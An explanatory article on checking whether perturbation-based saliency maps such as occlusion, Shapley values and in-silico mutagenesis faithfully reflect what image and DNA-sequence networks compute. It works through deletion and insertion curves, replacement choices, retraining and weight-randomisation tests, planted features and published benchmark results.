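If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water. A map that highlighted the boat would look more plausible to a person but would be wrong. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore argues that ordinary photographs have no correct map to compare with. A network that identifies a bird may also use the background, and nobody knows in advance whether it does.

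Viewers can't judge whether a map is faithful either. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a modified version of occlusion that reduces the influence of off-distribution inputs. In a test with 39 people, average trust ratings were about two standard deviations higher for the modified maps than for ordinary occlusion maps. But people can't see what the network computed by looking at a map, so their ratings show only which maps they find more convincing.

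### Repeating the map with one thing changed

No single test establishes faithfulness, but an experimenter can catch several errors by making the map again under slightly different conditions.

| Change | Sign of a problem | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Start the grid half a stride further right and down | The highlight moves with the grid | The stride is too large |
| Halve or double the patch width | A region stands out at only one size | The patch is too small to hide the evidence, or large enough to cover something else |
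| Use blur instead of grey | A region stands out with only one fill | The network responds to the fill |
| Draw new random samples | The scores change noticeably | There are too few samples |
| Cover a region that should not matter | It scores almost as highly as the highlight | The network responds to the patch itself |
| Explain another trained copy of the network | The highlight moves | The two copies use different evidence |

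A blank map can also result from a fill that hides too little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring superpixels. Filling each superpixel with its own average colour hid less information than filling them all with a single colour. The problem grew as the superpixels became smaller, because a small superpixel is already nearly uniform.

For methods that use random samples, the correlation between two independent runs shows how much of the map is noise. If the correlation is 0.8, the average of the two maps should have a correlation of 2 × 0.8/(1 + 0.8), or 0.89, with another such average. Reaching 0.95 would take about five times as many samples as one original run. The comparison works only if the two runs use different replacements. With marginal sampling, a second run of *DeepVis PredDiff* gives the same map unless the user changes the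 order of the images in its folder.

The irrelevant-region check relies on the rule that a feature with no effect on the output should score zero, as described in the 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. Few photographs contain a region that certainly has no effect, so an experimenter can instead cover the corners of many photographs and record how much the output changes. If corner patches often change the probability by 0.05, a highlight with a score of 0.04 is weak evidence.

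If two trained copies of a network produce different maps, both maps may be faithful, each to its own copy. The disagreement then matters only to someone who wants to use the network to learn about the world. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to tests that alter an image slightly and check whether the map stays the same. These tests largely ignore changes in the network's output, so they can reveal a weakness in the network rather than in the explanation method.

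A map can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. For example, if a network needs only one of two duplicate features, removing either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so both score zero. Shifting the grid or changing the random seed does not change those scores.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tests the map's ranking of the pixels. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring pixels, runs the network, and repeats with the next highest until none are left. If the ranking is right, the class probability should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

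Suppose an image has four patches, and a map ranks them A, B, C, D from most to least important. The network gives these probabilities as the experimenter removes patches from either end of the list:

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first (A, B, C, D) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Least important first (D, C, B, A) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

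The AUC is the sum of the five probabilities, with the first and last halved, divided by four. It is 0.31 when the most important patches are removed first and 0.67 when the least important are removed first. Reading the bottom row from right to left gives the insertion curve, because an image with D, C and B removed is the same as an empty image with A restored. The insertion AUC is therefore also 0.67.

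The two curves match in this way only if both tests use the same replacement. But in the standard versions, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), deletion sets pixels to zero, while insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image.

A deletion score is hard to interpret without a comparison. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a network for diagnosing plant diseases from photographs of leaves, compared two kinds of map with a random order on 200 images. Both maps did better than random on insertion (0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902) but worse on deletion (0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225). The study attributes the deletion result to evidence spread across the whole leaf, so that cutting out one compact region leaves most of it visible. This is plausible, but random deletion also scatters holes over the image, and *A Unified Study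 of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that isolated missing pixels can lower the score by making the image unlike the training data, apart from the effect of any information they remove.

A curve can also fall steeply because of an unusual weakness in the network. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared occlusion, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the pixels. The curve for integrated gradients fell by far the most steeply at first, then levelled off. The review linked this early fall to adversarial examples, which are small changes that fool a network without hiding the object, and found no such effect for occlusion or LRP.

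### The test removes pixels too

A deletion test is itself a perturbation experiment. Suppose an experimenter makes an occlusion map with non-overlapping grey patches, then tests it by deleting the same patches with the same grey. The map ranks the patches by how much the network's output fell when each was covered, so no other method can cause a larger fall with its first deletion, even if the network was responding to the grey. Other methods might do better on later deletions, because the effects of several patches may not add up.

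Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice of replacement affects such tests. They used 100 random ImageNet photographs and two copies of ResNet-50 with different training. They divided each image into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 superpixels, and filled the removed ones in five ways:

- with the dataset's average colour
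- with the same area of a random training image
- with a colour sampled from the image itself
- with simple inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels inwards
- with a diffusion model

This gave 40 versions of the test, each of which ranked six gradient or backward-pass methods and a random order. They produced 17 different rankings when the most important superpixels were deleted first, and 23 when the least important were deleted first. A researcher could therefore look for a version that favoured the method they wanted to promote.

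Much of the disagreement came from the random order's score, R. A map can beat random by at most R when the most important superpixels are replaced first, because its AUC cannot fall below zero, and by at most 1 − R when the least important are replaced first. A harsh replacement makes the probability collapse whichever superpixels are replaced first, so R is low and the usual deletion test has little room to distinguish between methods.

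Blücher and colleagues propose adding the two improvements over random, which cancels R. If R is 0.50 in the four-patch example, the improvements are 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19 and 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17. Their sum, 0.36, is the difference between the two AUCs. With this measure, the 40 tests produced only seven rankings, which differed just in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The standard deviation of LRP's score across the tests fell from about 0.11 to 0.02.

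*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses nearly the same measure, the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC, and calculates it with two replacements because the choice of replacement can affect the result. Agreement between tests doesn't prove they are right, because they all run the network on altered images.

The 2024 study also measured how much higher Shapley values score when they are tested with the same replacement used to make them. It made a set of values with each of four replacements and tested every set with all four. The matching set scored highest in three of the tests and was 0.0015 behind the highest in the other. When the test used inpainting, the values made with inpainting scored 0.47 and those made with the average colour scored 0.40, a gap larger than many of the differences between methods.

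### How perturbation maps rank

Blücher and colleagues then used ResNet-50 with 25 superpixels to compare perturbation methods with methods that use a backward pass. In the table, the inpainting test combines both deletion orders, while the diffusion test removes only the most important superpixels first. Both columns show the improvement over a random deletion order, but their scales differ, so only the rankings within each column are comparable. In the inpainting test, every perturbation method except the one in the second row also used inpainting. In the diffusion test, none of the perturbation methods used the same replacement as the test.

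| Method | Inpainting test | Diffusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best replacement tried | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, average colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Removing one superpixel (PredDiff) | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Inserting one superpixel | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Blücher and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods are significantly more faithful. The results support this for Shapley values in the inpainting test, but the lead of Shapley values over LRP nearly disappears in the diffusion test. PredDiff, the closest of these methods to an ordinary occlusion map, scored below LRP in both tests, although LRP needs only one backward pass. The comparison used only 25 superpixels, so it also provides little evidence about fine detail.

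*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found a similar trade-off in networks that label every pixel of an image. A method that alters regions of the image scored best on the deletion test but was the least stable, while a gradient method was the most stable and the fastest. The region method's high deletion score is partly to be expected, because the method changes the image in the same way as the test. The insertion test ranked the methods differently and tended to favour broader maps.

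*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) reports that explanation quality depends more on how the experimenter divides the image and smooths the result than on which perturbation method they choose.

### Training the network to expect missing patches

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, reduced the problem of off-distribution inputs by training the network further on ImageNet, with one random patch blacked out in half of the images. They then divided each test image into 16 patches, removed them one at a time and recorded the fall in the logit. They scored each map by the rank correlation between these falls and the total attribution in each patch.

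The extra training took about seven hours for ResNet-50 and hardly affected its accuracy on complete images. When Hesse and colleagues removed the patch whose loss was most damaging from each image, accuracy fell from 76 to 42 per cent in the original network, but only from 77 to 54 per cent in the retrained one. About a third of the original fall may therefore have occurred because the network had not been trained on images with black patches, although the extra training may also have improved the network's use of the rest of the image.

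The test covered 23 attribution methods, but the only perturbation methods among them were two versions of RISE. An occlusion map with the same 16 patches would automatically get a perfect score, because the test treats occlusion scores as the right answer. The test is therefore more useful for checking whether a faster method can replace occlusion. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the best method, a form of integrated gradients, had a correlation of only 0.25 with the occlusion scores, so it was a poor substitute for removing the patches. The ranking of the methods hardly depended on what replaced the removed patches, with correlations of 0.99 between black and random pixels and 0.96 between black and blur.

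### Retraining after removal and randomising the weights

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough retraining test. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from every image in a dataset, trained a new network on what remained and measured how far accuracy fell. The drop should be large if those pixels were the important ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that several of the methods they tested did little better than a random ranking.

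Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion. Testing it would require an occlusion map for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. At 2,809 passes per map, this would take about four months with ResNet-50 on the T4 card, not counting retraining.

Hesse and colleagues raise two objections to the test. It retrains a separate network for each attribution method, so it doesn't compare explanations of the same model. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map highlights a whole bird, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the retrained network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, and the map scores poorly even though it is good.

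Adebayo and colleagues introduced a different check in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and made the map again. A map that depends on what the network learned should change, but some methods produced similar maps before and after, apparently because those methods mainly traced edges in the image. This experiment did not include occlusion either.

Occlusion should easily pass a check that randomises the network's weights, because its scores come directly from the network's outputs, which change with the weights. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an occlusion map is faithful. The map can depend on the trained weights and still mostly reflect the network's response to grey squares. Failing isn't conclusive for any method, because a convolutional network with random weights may still respond to edges. Anyone who tries this check with occlusion should compare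 the raw scores, because software that stretches every map to the full colour range can make tiny fluctuations look like evidence. This could happen with a randomised classifier that has 1,000 classes and gives each a probability near 0.001.

### Planted features

Researchers can also construct images where they know which features matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* describes pictures of circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds contain no information about the class, so a map that highlights them is probably wrong.

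*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses images of artificial birds with removable parts. Removing the beak gives a picture of a bird without a beak, so there is no need to choose a colour for the gap. But results for artificial images may not carry over to photographs. In a later benchmark, Hesse and colleagues found that integrated gradients worked best with a black reference image for the artificial birds, but with one of random pixel values for photographs.

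Adding a watermark to images can help test whether a map highlights what is conspicuous or what is useful. *Feature salience* (2026) compared networks trained with a watermark that was a clue to the class, a watermark that was not, and no watermark. It concludes that the explanations are driven by how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is. It tested five explanation methods, but not occlusion. If a network has learned to ignore the watermark, covering it should not change the output unless the network responds to the covering patch itself.

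*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that planting a useful feature in the data does not guarantee that the trained network uses it. The planted feature is a reliable answer to check a map against only if the model was built by hand to use it. For example, Blücher and colleagues first tested PredDiff on formula-based data, and it recovered the planted interaction. If it had not, the reason might have been that the trained model had not learned the interaction.

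A hand-built model allows an exact test of occlusion. Suppose the model outputs the average brightness of a white square 10 pixels wide in the middle of a larger image. An experimenter slides a black patch over the image one pixel at a time and scores each pixel by the average drop in output over the patches that cover it. Patches that miss the square score zero, so the method finds the right place. But with a patch 20 pixels wide, only 17 per cent of the map's total score lies inside the square, because each patch spreads its score over everything it covers. With a 5-pixel patch, the share is 71 per cent. A test that measures the share inside the planted feature would therefore penalise a large patch even though every measurement was correct.

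A benchmark can avoid this by defining the correct answer through interventions, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does. But the correct answer is then a kind of perturbation score, which again favours perturbation methods.

### Comparisons on DNA sequences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-based modeling of low-affinity transcription factor–DNA binding through deep learning*, tested how much explanations depend on details of training. They trained networks to predict how strongly pairs of fruit-fly proteins bind to 14-letter DNA sequences. For one pair, three training configurations gave almost equally accurate networks, with R² between 0.980 and 0.985. They explained these networks' predictions with ISM, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and DeconvNet, another method that works backwards through the network.

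All three protein-DNA networks should recognise the strong binding site TGATTTAT. ISM highlighted it consistently, while the other methods occasionally gave negative scores to the pairs TG or TA. Wang and colleagues also mapped 105 strongly binding sequences and measured how well the maps from the three configurations agreed. ISM's maps agreed better than those from gradient times input and SHAP. ISM was also the least sensitive to training settings in a different, attention-based architecture.

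The comparison with DeepLIFT is weaker. Its software did not work with the main network, so Wang and colleagues ran it on a different one, and they left it out of the test of 105 sequences.

ISM's consistency follows partly from its definition. If two networks give the same predictions for a sequence and all its single-letter variants, their ISM tables must be identical. Their gradients can still differ, because a gradient depends on inputs between valid letters, such as nine-tenths of an A, which never occur in training. For example, x and x² are equal when x is 0 or 1, so removing a letter by changing x from 1 to 0 changes both outputs by the same amount, but their gradients at x = 1 are 1 and 2.

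This makes ISM a good choice for studying what similar networks have in common. It doesn't show that the other methods are unfaithful, because the networks may differ internally, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that their sequences were short enough to contain only one binding site each. In longer sequences, another site may compensate for a mutation, and they suggest other methods might then be more suitable.

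*Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* compared ISM with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the convolutional layers to find important regions. The two methods largely highlighted the same motifs, but ISM defined them more sharply. The researchers judged this by eye. They had also ranked the promoters by how distinct the ISM scores were, which would favour ISM if they chose their examples from the top of that list.

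The same study used ISM to separate two overlapping motifs, IME1 and UME6. At 2,177 sites where IME1 occurred alone, its letters had a neutral or slightly positive effect on predicted gene activity. At 365 sites where it occurred with UME6, its score was strongly negative. The network had therefore learned an effect for IME1 that varies with context.
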